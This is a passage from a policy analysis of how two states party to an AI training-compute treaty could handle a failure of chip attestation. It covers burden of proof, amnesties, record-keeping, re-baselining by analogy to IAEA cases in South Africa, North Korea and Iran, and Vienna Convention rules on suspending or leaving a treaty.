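The *standard of proof* determines how strong the evidence must be, and the *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. After a systemic flaw is found, much of the evidence will be inconclusive, so the burden will often decide the result.

| Rule | If A was honest | If A cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Past findings stand unless B rebuts them | A keeps its clean record | A probably escapes |
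| All past findings lapse | A loses its clean record | A loses its cover, but nobody has to investigate |
| The period counts as unverified, and a panel reviews it | A is neither cleared nor accused | The review may find the breach |
| A must prove its innocence | A probably fails | A probably fails |

Letting past findings stand makes sense if A almost certainly could not have used the flaw. If there is a 1% chance that A could have used it, the probability that A cheated is still below 0.2%. But letting the findings stand would also protect a state whose own laboratory had extracted the keys a year earlier, and B would have to keep accepting records that it knows somebody could have forged.

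If every finding lapses, the parties discard good evidence along with bad. In the running example, each party's 20 tapped sites have a separate record of their traffic, and the attestation flaw does not weaken that record if the taps are independent.

Requiring A to prove its innocence would be the worst rule. Even among states that could certainly have exploited the flaw, about 95 in 100 of those with clean results from the other layers would be honest, and most of these honest states would fail the test. B has the same chips and the same gap in its records, so both parties could end up in breach on the same day. No state would report a flaw under such a rule.

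The parties should therefore treat the affected period as unverified, with a deadline like the one in Massachusetts. The expert panel would have 90 days to list the past findings that it can support without attestation. Those findings would stand, and in the running example they would probably cover the 20 tapped sites. The findings for the other 80 would become unverified. A could no longer cite them as proof of compliance, and B could not cite the gap as proof of a breach. The panel would then have up to a year to review those sites. It would close the file unless it found evidence of cheating, so that A would not remain under suspicion indefinitely.

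The standard of proof should depend on what B wants to do. A chance of about 5% that A cheated is a good reason to check more of A's old logs, but not to punish A. To raise that chance to 50%, B would need evidence about 18 times as likely to appear if A had cheated as if it had not. To reach 95%, the evidence would have to be about 340 times as likely. One odd power reading would rarely be enough, but several independent clues might be. A finding of violation should require a probability close to 95%, and the accuser should bear the burden of proof.

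The panel should also allow a margin for error. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the test limit a year would not count as violations. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to enforcing a speed limit, since police do not usually stop a driver who is barely above it. By that standard, analysts would conclude that a violation was likely only if a reading reached about 180 to 190 kilotons. Estimates of old training runs may be less precise, so the panel might look only for runs of at least twice the ceiling.

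### Why A cannot prove that it never cheated

No single document could show that A never carried out a forbidden run. The nearest substitute is a full account of what its chips did, like the histories of nuclear production that IAEA inspectors tried to reconstruct in South Africa and North Korea. But to rule out even one forbidden run, A would have to account for more than 99.4% of its chip capacity over the 18 months. Ordinary idle time and lost logs would leave more than 0.6% unaccounted for.

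Random checks of past work are more realistic. Suppose A declared what its chips were doing at all times and kept enough data to re-run any stretch of that work. A forbidden run at the 80 untapped sites would have used about 0.7% of their total chip time, and A would have had to hide it with false declarations. If the panel picked about 450 stretches at random, weighted by chip time, and re-ran them on a trusted cluster, it would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false stretch.

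The checks work only if A deposited hashes of its work when it did the work. Otherwise, A could use the months after the discovery to compute convincing results for jobs it never ran. A party that met its obligations under the storage rules and passed the checks should get its clean record back, even though a small doubt would remain.

### Amnesty for a party that confesses

An *amnesty* would go further than the safe harbour by offering a lighter penalty to a state that confesses to using the flaw. The other party would learn what happened and how to detect it next time, and might avoid years of accusations. But states might cheat if they expect to be forgiven.

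Let *G* be what A gained from a forbidden run, *r* the chance that the review proves it, *P* the full penalty and *C* the cost of confessing. A guilty state does better by confessing if *C* is less than *r* × *P*. But if *C* is less than *G*, it can cheat, confess and still come out ahead. The amnesty therefore works only if

G < C < r × P

Suppose the penalty for concealment is 120 points, as in the earlier example, and the forbidden run was worth 20. If the review has a 30% chance of proving the breach, an amnesty with a penalty between 20 and 36 points will attract confessions and still keep cheating unprofitable. If the chance is only 10%, the upper limit falls to 12 points, which is less than the run was worth, so no amnesty can do both. An amnesty therefore works only if the review is credible.

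Tax authorities use the same principle. In 2009 the United States let people with secret foreign bank accounts come forward, pay their back taxes and accept a reduced penalty. About 15,000 did, while the Swiss bank UBS was handing customers' names to American officials.

Confessing does not undo the training. A could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, so the penalty has to be something other than deletion. For example, A could accept a training ceiling ten times lower for a year and resident inspectors at its largest sites. It would also have to explain how it forged the records and which chips it used.

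The amnesty should open once, for perhaps 60 days after the panel confirms the failure, and close before the panel reports any results. Otherwise a guilty state would wait to see whether the review was going badly for it before confessing. The amnesty should not cover a breach that the panel can already prove. States could confess privately to the joint technical commission, because a government that would deny a breach in public may still admit it to a rival.

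### What to store from the first day

The review can only be as good as the evidence the parties have kept. Many of the necessary records are cheap to store.

| What to keep | What it could show later |
|---|---|
| A hash of each chip's record every minute | Whether anyone changed the record afterwards |
| Raw power readings and network samples | Whether the declared work fits the measurements, using better methods than at the time |
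| Saved models, code and data from declared jobs | Whether the work was real |
| Sealed chips of each type, with each version of the firmware | When the flaw first appeared |
| Bug reports and laboratory notes, with dated hashes | Who knew about the flaw, and when |

At 32 bytes a hash, the records of a million chips would take up about 17 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. Recording every server's power use once a second would take about 32 terabytes a year. Saved models are much larger and more sensitive, so their owner could keep them and deposit only the hashes. The owner would have to produce a file if the panel drew it for checking, and losing many files would count against the owner.

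The archive must not depend on the keys it might one day replace. Both governments and a neutral custodian should hold copies of the hashes on machines that use different chips. Each evening they could combine the day's hashes into a single hash and publish it. If anyone later altered an old record, it would no longer match a hash that had been public for months.

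## Making and checking a new baseline declaration

The parties also need a new starting point for future checks. Each side's original baseline declaration listed its chips, sites and models, and the attested records then tracked every change. With 18 months of those records in doubt, neither side can be sure that the other's list is still right. *Re-baselining* means making and checking a new declaration to replace the old one. Nuclear inspectors have attempted something similar in several countries, and have usually found it much easier to count what a country holds now than to establish what it made in the past.

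### From declaration to agreed unknowns

The parties begin by choosing a reference date and keeping everything where it is on that date. The standstill already restricts chip movements. Without that restriction, a party could take servers that inspectors had counted at one site and move them overnight to fill a gap at another. Inspectors should also seal each rack when they finish with it.

Each party then makes a new declaration. It lists every chip by serial number and location, every stored model by its hash, and every chip it has bought, sold or scrapped since the agreement began, and it reports what its chips did in that time. Both parties should deposit a hash of the full declaration on the same day, before the first count, so that neither can adjust its list after seeing what the inspectors find. The safe harbour should cover honest corrections to the old declaration made in the new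 one. Otherwise a party that discovers an old mistake has a reason to repeat it in the new declaration.

Inspectors next count what is there, and the panel compares the count with the books:

expected stock = opening stock + purchases − sales − scrapped chips

Suppose A began with 1,000,000 chips, bought 60,000 and scrapped 60,000, so it should still have 1,000,000. If inspectors count 998,600, then 1,400 are missing, and those chips would need more than five and a half years to complete a run at the ceiling. The panel also has to compare serial numbers one by one, because comparing only totals could miss a larger problem. If 5,000 listed chips are missing and inspectors find 5,000 that appear on no list, the totals still match.

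Most differences will have ordinary explanations, such as a typing error, a chip out for repair or a scrapped server that nobody reported. A party might have 30 days to explain each difference with documents before inspectors follow it up. Some will never be explained, and the parties should sign a list of these that states the largest violation each one could hide.

### South Africa's uranium balance

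South Africa is the best example of a successful reconstruction. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory that October. The agency had to decide whether the inventory included all the highly enriched uranium that a pilot plant at Valindaba had produced between 1978 and 1990.

Inspectors compared the plant's operating records with a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. All the uranium-235 that enters a plant must end up in the product, in the waste or in losses, so inspectors who know the feed and the waste can calculate how much product there should be. The waste is hard to account for because there is so much of it. If the plant's measurement of the uranium-235 concentration in 250 tonnes of waste is off by 0.01 percentage points, the balance is off by 25 kilograms,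 the amount of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

The balance at first showed an apparent discrepancy. South Africa gave inspectors the plant's daily records and let them visit places it had not declared. In September 1993, after nearly two years of work, the IAEA concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion, that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, until 2010.

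In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before signing. The inventory included the uranium from the bombs, but the figures didn't show what it had been used for. An account of past computing would have the same weakness, since it could give the correct total while misdescribing the jobs that were run.

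South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had given up its weapons and had no reason to hide how much uranium it had made. The case is therefore good evidence that records can establish past production when a government cooperates, but it provides little evidence about governments that do not.

### North Korea's plutonium samples

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in a single batch in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped laboratory surfaces to collect particles.

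The samples contained a clock. One isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place:

share of plutonium-241 that has decayed = 1 − 2^(−years / 14.3)

The share is 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. The particles fell into several groups, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown. There had to be more plutonium somewhere, more waste, or both.

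The inspectors could tell that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. The missing amount might have been a few grams or enough for one or two bombs. To narrow this down, the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. The question was still open in 2008, sixteen years after the first declaration. North Korea gave American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records that year, but the talks broke down in December over written rules for checking them, including the right to take samples.

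The declaration failed because plutonium carries physical evidence that its owner could not alter. The only comparable evidence of past computing is whatever someone the owner does not control has kept.

### Iran from 2021 to late 2026

The IAEA lost its baseline for Iran in stages. In February 2021, Iran stopped allowing the extra inspections it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept recording at centrifuge workshops, but the recordings stayed in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, the equipment could run for only three months without servicing. Inspectors planned to collect the recordings to fill the gap if the deal was revived, but they lost some of the data after an incident at the Karaj workshop that June.

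In June 2022 Iran had the equipment removed. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) estimated that if the cameras were back within three or four weeks, the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored recordings, but that a longer gap would require much stricter measures. The cameras did not come back, and the agency judged in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made.

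Enriched uranium was different, because inspectors kept measuring it until June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The agency used Iran's figures, inspections up to the day before the attacks and the plants' past output to estimate the stock on the first day of the attacks at 9,874.9 kilograms. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which contains enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, so less than 2% of the most sensitive material was only estimated. The total was well established on 12 June 2025, but nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm it since.

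The two losses would need different repairs. Tariq Rauf, who used to head verification policy at the IAEA, explains in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that the agency still has its records from just before the attacks, including a count of tagged storage cylinders. The 60% uranium could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long. If Iran produced them, inspectors could check the tags and measure the contents. Rauf proposes that IAEA teams help Iran recover and sort the remaining material, then rebuild the accounting zones in which inspectors track every transfer. Some of that material may be scattered in rubble, so doubts could remain even with Iran's full help.

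Counting is much less useful for the centrifuges, because inspectors can count only the machines they know where to find. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) estimated that the attacks destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 installed machines. But Iran could have made others after February 2021 and never installed them at a declared plant.

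Attempts to restart inspections have failed so far. Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical steps in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Satellite images then showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June the IAEA could check only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power station. On 9 September its board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes this as the first such report in 20 years.

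The two sides disagree about who is to blame. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States say that no technical or safety reason keeps inspectors out and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards duties. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of attack. The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first attacks.

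A full declaration is also a list of targets, so Iran's objection would apply to any new baseline. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes Iran's complaint, sent to IAEA member states on 18 November, that it had no guarantee attackers would not use what inspectors learned. States that have just discovered a flaw in their chips are in a calmer position than states at war, but relations might worsen during a long repair. A party could deposit a separate hash for each site's entry and reveal the entry only when an inspection team was ready to travel there. The other side would then know that the list was fixed, but not yet where every site was. This would mainly protect small and military sites, since satellites can already find the large ones.

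The IAEA's reports on Iran include a table worth copying, which lists when inspectors last verified each commitment. In the September 2025 report, the dates run from February 2021 for centrifuge manufacture to 11 June 2025 for one of the enrichment plants. A similar table for A and B would show when each site was last reliably verified, so that one broken record wouldn't cast doubt on everything else.

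### Nuclear archaeology

When records are missing, some of the evidence may survive in the equipment. In 1993, the physicist Steve Fetter proposed that inspectors could verify a country's past plutonium production by measuring the permanent parts of its reactors, a method he called *nuclear archaeology*.

The best-developed version uses graphite, which many plutonium reactors contain in large blocks. Graphite has traces of boron. Neutrons destroy one of its isotopes, boron-10, and hardly affect the other, boron-11, so the ratio between them falls as the reactor runs:

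neutrons per square centimetre = ln(original ratio / present ratio) / σ

Here σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs a neutron, and is about 3.8 × 10^−21 square centimetres for slow neutrons. If the ratio has fallen from 0.25 to 0.05, about 4.2 × 10^20 neutrons have passed through each square centimetre at that point. A computer model of the reactor uses such readings to estimate how much plutonium it made. Boron-10 runs out in a reactor with a long life, so researchers then measure elements that change more slowly, such as titanium.

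*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that the method gives the total plutonium made over the reactor's life without relying on the owner's records, but needs several hundred samples from across the core. American researchers tried it in the 1990s on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. Errors of a few percent seem achievable under good conditions. Other researchers are studying evidence outside the reactor, and *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) examines what can be learned from reprocessing waste.

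An error of a few percent matters more in a larger programme. If a country has made 40 kilograms of plutonium, a 5% error is two kilograms, which is too little for a bomb by the IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms. If it has made 50 tonnes, the same percentage is 2.5 tonnes, enough for more than 300 bombs.

Even a government with full access to its own records may not do much better. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium the country had made or acquired since 1944. After subtracting everything it knew it had used, lost or given away, the department should have had 2.8 tonnes more than it did. It attributed the difference to measurement errors, material stuck in pipes, and poor early estimates of waste. An update in 2012 still left 2.4 tonnes unexplained, enough for 300 bombs, though a gap like this can arise without theft. If the United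 States could not account for its own plutonium to within 2%, a rival working from A's records should not expect that precision.

The method also requires access, and North Korea broke off inspections before anyone could take graphite samples. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* therefore favours detecting antineutrinos, particles that pass through a reactor's shielding, while the reactor runs. If the owner later expels the inspectors, they still have the record up to that day. Daily deposits of hashes would protect A's and B's records in the same way.

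### Counting the chips

AI chips should be easier to count than uranium or centrifuges because they are separate objects with serial numbers, and their owner usually didn't make them. The factory records how many it ships, its memory suppliers record how many memory chips they sell, and the chipmaker records warranties and repairs. To hide a purchase, A would have to get several companies, some of them abroad, to change their records in the same way.

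This works less well for a state that makes its own chips, because it could control all those records. Inspectors would need access to the factory. They could compare its declared output with its purchases of silicon wafers, memory and imported equipment, much as the uranium balance compares product with feed. The result would have an error margin, since the share of working chips on each wafer varies.

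Second-hand sales and smuggling are a problem for both kinds of state. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner. If only 1% of those were in a hidden site in A, they would match one of A's average data centres and could finish a forbidden run in 290 days. Counting declared sites would not find them. The parties would have to trace as many of these chips as possible through sellers, and rely on intelligence and informants for the rest.

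Inspectors could count declared chips almost exactly. If the flaw is in the firmware, they could do the count while the chips make new keys, which would take a little over eight weeks. A flaw in the silicon would require a separate round of visits, which would take about four weeks with the reserve inspectors.

### Reconstructing 18 months of computing

Past use is much harder to establish. A chip holds no physical evidence of its past use comparable to the graphite in a reactor. Its transistors age slightly as it runs, but heat and voltage also affect ageing, so measuring it could give at most a rough idea of how long the chip was on. The parties therefore have to work from records.

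Energy bills are the most useful of these, because an outside company usually issues them. In the running example, a busy chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, so a run at the ceiling uses about 69,000 megawatt-hours. Suppose a site should have used 108,000 megawatt-hours over 18 months for its declared jobs, idle time and cooling, but its bills show 112,000. The unexplained 4,000 megawatt-hours could have powered about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of a run at the ceiling.

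The weak step is converting energy into operations, because well-written code might do a third more useful work than poor code for nearly the same power. A could therefore declare that a permitted job ran inefficiently, finish it early, and use the remaining time for something else. Stored checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, help the panel detect this. When the panel re-runs a sampled training step from a checkpoint on the same type of chip, it checks both the result and the code's speed. It has to allow for small differences in the result, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

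Even a careful account would leave a large remainder. Over 18 months, or 4.73 × 10^7 seconds, A's fleet could perform

10^6 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 4.73 × 10^7 seconds = 1.9 × 10^28 operations

An uncertainty of 5% is about 9.5 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times the permitted maximum for one run. Random errors at 100 sites would partly cancel and might reduce the overall uncertainty to 0.5%, but that is still almost a full run. Catching one forbidden run 95% of the time, while wrongly suspecting no more than 5% of honest parties, would require a standard error of about 0.16%. Judging by the American plutonium figures, probably nobody will achieve this.

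The fleet-wide figure is somewhat misleading, however, because a training run happens at particular sites. An average site could perform 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 18 months, and 5% of that is less than a tenth of the ceiling. A whole run at one such site would use more than half of its capacity, too much to hide within the 5% error. To stay within 5% everywhere, A would have had to spread the run over at least 11 average sites, or three sites of 50,000 chips, for the full 18 months. It would also have needed fast links between the sites, and many people would have known about the run. The panel should therefore check the accounts site by site and examine old network contracts between sites.

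This argument covers only computing that A did not declare. A could also have declared all of its computing but described some of it falsely. Power figures cannot reveal false descriptions, so the panel has to re-run random samples of the declared work, as in the review of past compliance. A state that lacks either the checkpoints or the energy records for a site cannot show that the site complied in the past.

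### Models that nobody declared

Re-baselining is weakest for the models themselves because they can be copied. A country can move plutonium or change its form, but it cannot turn one kilogram into two. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors find nothing missing, and watching a country delete the model does little to show that no copies remain.

A party can declare every model it stores, and inspectors can check that whatever is running at declared sites matches a deposited hash, but they have no comparable way to check that the declaration is complete. A hidden model needs little equipment for private use. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, or four ordinary servers, which satellites could not detect. Serving millions of users would take far more chips and would be much harder to hide.

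The advantage of a hidden model may fade. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, a model trained with twice the permitted computing would lose its lead in about eight months, and one trained with ten times the permitted amount in about two years. But the owner might use the model in the meantime to develop better methods. The parties should expect some of this risk to remain and list it among the agreed unknowns.

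### When the baseline is good enough

*Degraded mode* is the period between a layer's confirmed failure and its repair or replacement, during which special rules apply. It should end when the parties can again detect a new violation in time. If they waited for a complete account of the past, it would never end. South Africa was under ordinary inspections for well over a decade before the IAEA reached its broader conclusion.

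| Subject | Good enough when | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Inspectors have matched all but 2,000 of a party's chips by serial number | That party's training ceiling falls |
| Undeclared chips | Makers' and sellers' records fit the count, and inspectors have followed up every specific lead | More visits to undeclared places |
| New records | Repaired chips or independent taps cover 95% of the party's chips | The other sites keep the temporary rules |
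| Past use | The panel has finished its site accounts and re-runs | The gaps go on the signed list |
| Models | Every model in service matches a declared hash | Unlisted models go offline until their owner explains them |

The figure is 2,000 because that many missing chips would need about four years for a run at the ceiling, which would give other layers time to find them. About 7,900 could finish within a year, which is too risky. A majority of the expert panel should decide whether a party has met the tests. With a firmware flaw, A and B might pass in six or seven months, allowing a month after the repair for leftover differences. With a flaw in the silicon, they could pass years before the last new chip arrived if enough sites installed taps.

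Some gaps will outlast degraded mode, and the parties can compensate for them permanently. For missing chips, a lower ceiling makes sense, because an operator could train a model up to the legal limit at a declared site, copy it, and continue the training on hidden chips. The final model would exceed the limit by whatever computing the hidden chips added. If 2,000 chips are missing, they could add about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, so A's ceiling should fall from 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^25. This covers only one year of hidden training, and allowing for more would mean a lower ceiling. Each party's ceiling should depend on its own gap and rise again if it finds the chips, which gives it a reason to keep looking.

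The same remedy cannot work for past use, because subtracting 9.5 × 10^26 operations from a ceiling of 10^26 gives a negative number. A lower ceiling might also help a party that had cheated, because its secret model would stay ahead of its rival's legal ones for longer. Wider inspection is a better remedy. The parties could require independent taps at every site above 20,000 chips, keep visits at four a week instead of two, and continue the staff interviews about the old period. They could also ask each other to explain any product or research result that seems beyond the declared models. These measures would not find a model that its owner never used, but such a model would give its owner little advantage.

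## Suspending obligations: what treaty law allows and what a clause must add

Repairs, extra inspections and a new baseline may still leave the parties with too little evidence. Suppose the network taps share the chips' flaw, new chips are three years away, and engineers have found a way to train large models across the standstill's slow lines. State B has no proof that state A has cheated, but B's government is no longer willing to limit its own training on the basis of trust. If the treaty doesn't say whether B may temporarily stop complying, general treaty law gives B very little help.

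Most of that law is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how states make, apply and end treaties. Under Article 42, a party may suspend a treaty only on a ground found in the treaty itself or in the convention. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice treated the main rules on ending and suspending treaties as largely customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the convention.

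A and B could agree to suspend the treaty, since both have lost the same evidence. Article 57 allows this at any time if all parties consent. But A might refuse because it is ahead or already cheating. B would then need a ground for suspending the treaty alone.

### The Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared damage to the groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia then began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary declared that it was terminating the treaty, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted the river. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

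Hungary defended its decision on five grounds, including impossibility, changed circumstances and Czechoslovakia's breaches. The International Court of Justice rejected all five and held that the treaty was still in force. A dispute over dams differs greatly from one over AI, and both states had agreed to let the court decide, which rivals in an AI dispute might not do. But B's lawyers would have to rely on the same articles as Hungary's.

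### Material breach

Article 60 lets a party to a two-state treaty suspend all or part of it after a *material breach* by the other. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty with many members, the others can suspend it by unanimous agreement. One member can also act alone if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a forbidden training run might. A no-fault failure gives B no such right, because A has violated nothing.

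B also cannot act merely because it expects a breach. When Hungary ended the treaty, Czechoslovakia was still building its substitute. The court ruled that only the later diversion of the river was unlawful, so Hungary had acted too early. Likewise, B could not suspend an AI treaty just because A could now forge records.

Careless drafting could create a breach by accident. If the treaty obliges each party to supply authentic records from every chip, a leaked key might put both in breach on the same day. A safer duty would be to install the approved equipment and not tamper with it, which both parties can still do after the flaw is discovered. Even if both parties were in breach, the treaty would not end automatically. In the Danube case, both states had breached their treaty, and the court still refused to let one of them terminate it.

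### Impossibility

Article 61 covers the "permanent disappearance or destruction" of an object that the parties need to carry out the treaty. A temporary loss justifies only suspension. A party cannot rely on an impossibility that its own breach caused, so a state that had illegally hidden the flaw might be unable to invoke Article 61.

The chips still exist, so B would have to argue that the lost object is the secrecy of their keys. Hungary similarly argued that the object could be a legal arrangement, in its case a joint investment compatible with protecting the environment. The International Court of Justice left that question open because the treaty gave the parties ways to adjust the project, so the arrangement had not disappeared. The court also noted that the states that drafted the convention had refused to extend Article 61 to serious financial difficulties.

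The flaw makes it impossible for B to supply trustworthy records, so impossibility might excuse B from the duty to supply them. It would not release B from the ceiling, because B can still keep its training runs below 10^26 operations.

### Changed circumstances

Article 62, on a *fundamental change of circumstances*, may seem to be B's best chance. It requires a change that the parties did not foresee and that radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent.

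B could probably show that verification was an essential basis of its consent, and the treaty's preamble might say so. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recognises in its preamble that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify compliance.

The other conditions are harder to meet. B's main obligation is still to stay below the ceiling, and doing so is no more expensive than before. B could reply that the bargain has changed because restraint is much riskier when it cannot check A. But Hungary also argued that its bargain had become much worse, and the court found that the project's expected profits had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations. It added that courts should accept this plea only in exceptional cases.

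B would also struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseen, since negotiators would know about the TEE.fail attack of 2025. The court did not consider new environmental knowledge "completely unforeseen", partly because three articles of the Danube treaty let the parties take account of it.

A clause on verification failures would therefore probably rule out invoking Article 62 for any failure it covers. This should not discourage negotiators from writing one, because Article 62 would probably not have helped B anyway. B could still try to invoke the article for something far beyond what the clause describes, such as the loss of all six verification layers at once.

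If the flaw was already in the silicon when the parties signed, B might instead plead error under Article 48, which applies when a state consented because it believed something untrue. But the article does not apply if the circumstances gave the state reason to suspect an error, as the 2025 attack did. The remedy is also too strong, since it would invalidate B's consent to the whole treaty.

### Notice, and conduct during a suspension

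Even with a valid ground, Article 65 requires B to notify A of what it plans to do and why, and then normally wait at least three months. In that time, A's million chips could complete about 31 runs at the ceiling. B could claim special urgency to shorten the wait. Hungary gave only six days' notice, and the International Court of Justice counted this against it. If A objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement, and after 12 months either can start non-binding conciliation.

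Waiting quietly is also risky. Under Article 45, a state can lose its right to invoke a breach or changed circumstances if it knows the facts and behaves as though the treaty still applies. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell B to protest immediately, even if B would rather give the engineers time.

Another difficulty is that, except after a breach, Article 44 of the convention normally requires a party to suspend the whole treaty or none of it. A party can suspend particular clauses only if the ground for suspension concerns them alone, they are separable from the rest, and they were not an essential basis of the other side's consent. The training ceiling was the main reason for the agreement, so B probably could not suspend it and keep the inspections. If B suspended the whole treaty, it would lose access to A's sites when it trusted A least.

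During a lawful suspension, Article 72 frees the parties from performing the treaty toward each other, but they must avoid acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. Deleting logs or breaking seals would clearly be such an act. A large training run is harder to classify, because the suspension would permit it but nobody could undo it afterwards.

### Countermeasures, force majeure and necessity

The separate law of *state responsibility* determines whether a state has an excuse for breaking an obligation, though even a good excuse does not end the treaty. It also determines what the state owes the other side if it has no excuse.

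A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act. The injured state must first ask the other to stop, and its response must be proportionate. The response must also aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and therefore be reversible. In a no-fault failure, A has done nothing unlawful, so B cannot take countermeasures. If A later refused to admit inspectors, B might lawfully keep A's inspectors out in return. A forbidden training run would be much harder to justify as a countermeasure, because B could not reverse it. Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube failed the proportionality test, even though Hungary had broken the treaty first.

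*Force majeure* excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. It might excuse A for sending records that nobody can trust, but it would not excuse a run above the ceiling, since nothing prevents A from staying below it.

*Necessity* is B's most likely excuse. B would have to show that breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. B would say the peril is that A might be secretly training a dangerous or militarily decisive model. B must also not have helped cause the situation, and its act must not seriously harm an essential interest of A's.

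The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but ruled that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. It added that Hungary had other options, such as treating the river water, even though they would have cost more. B would face the same two objections. If B puts the chance that A has cheated at about 5%, as in the earlier calculation, the peril is still only a possibility. B would also have to show that more inspectors or new taps could not deal with the peril at any reasonable cost.

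A successful plea of necessity would excuse B only temporarily. The court said that necessity can leave a treaty dormant, but the duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends. Hungary accepted that even a valid plea would not have exempted it from compensating its partner.

### The usual way out of an arms control treaty

These strict rules matter less in practice because most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause. A party can typically leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a clause and requires 90 days' notice. The Danube treaty had none, so Hungary had to rely on the Vienna Convention.

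Because the clause says "if it decides", B would not have to prove a breach, an unforeseen change or an imminent peril to anyone else. In December 2001 the United States used this kind of clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and other states. It did not accuse Russia of a violation, and the treaty ended six months later.

A government that has lost its main evidence about a rival could make at least as good a case for withdrawing. But withdrawal is permanent, and it ends the inspections along with the limits. The right to withdraw also does not include a right to suspend part of a treaty, which Article 44 allows only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. A worried government can therefore leave easily but has almost no lawful way to pause its obligations. Russia nonetheless announced a suspension of New START in 2023, although the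 treaty had no clause providing for one.

### What the draft AI agreements provide

None of the 15 articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers suspending obligations. Under its dispute article, a party accused of possible non-compliance must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes. But the article provides no remedy if the council finds that the equipment failed and nobody broke the rules. The parties would have to fall back on the rule for shutting down chips that nobody can verify.

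The draft's withdrawal clause uses the familiar wording about extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they know of, but they want to stop a state from leaving and then racing to build a superintelligent system.

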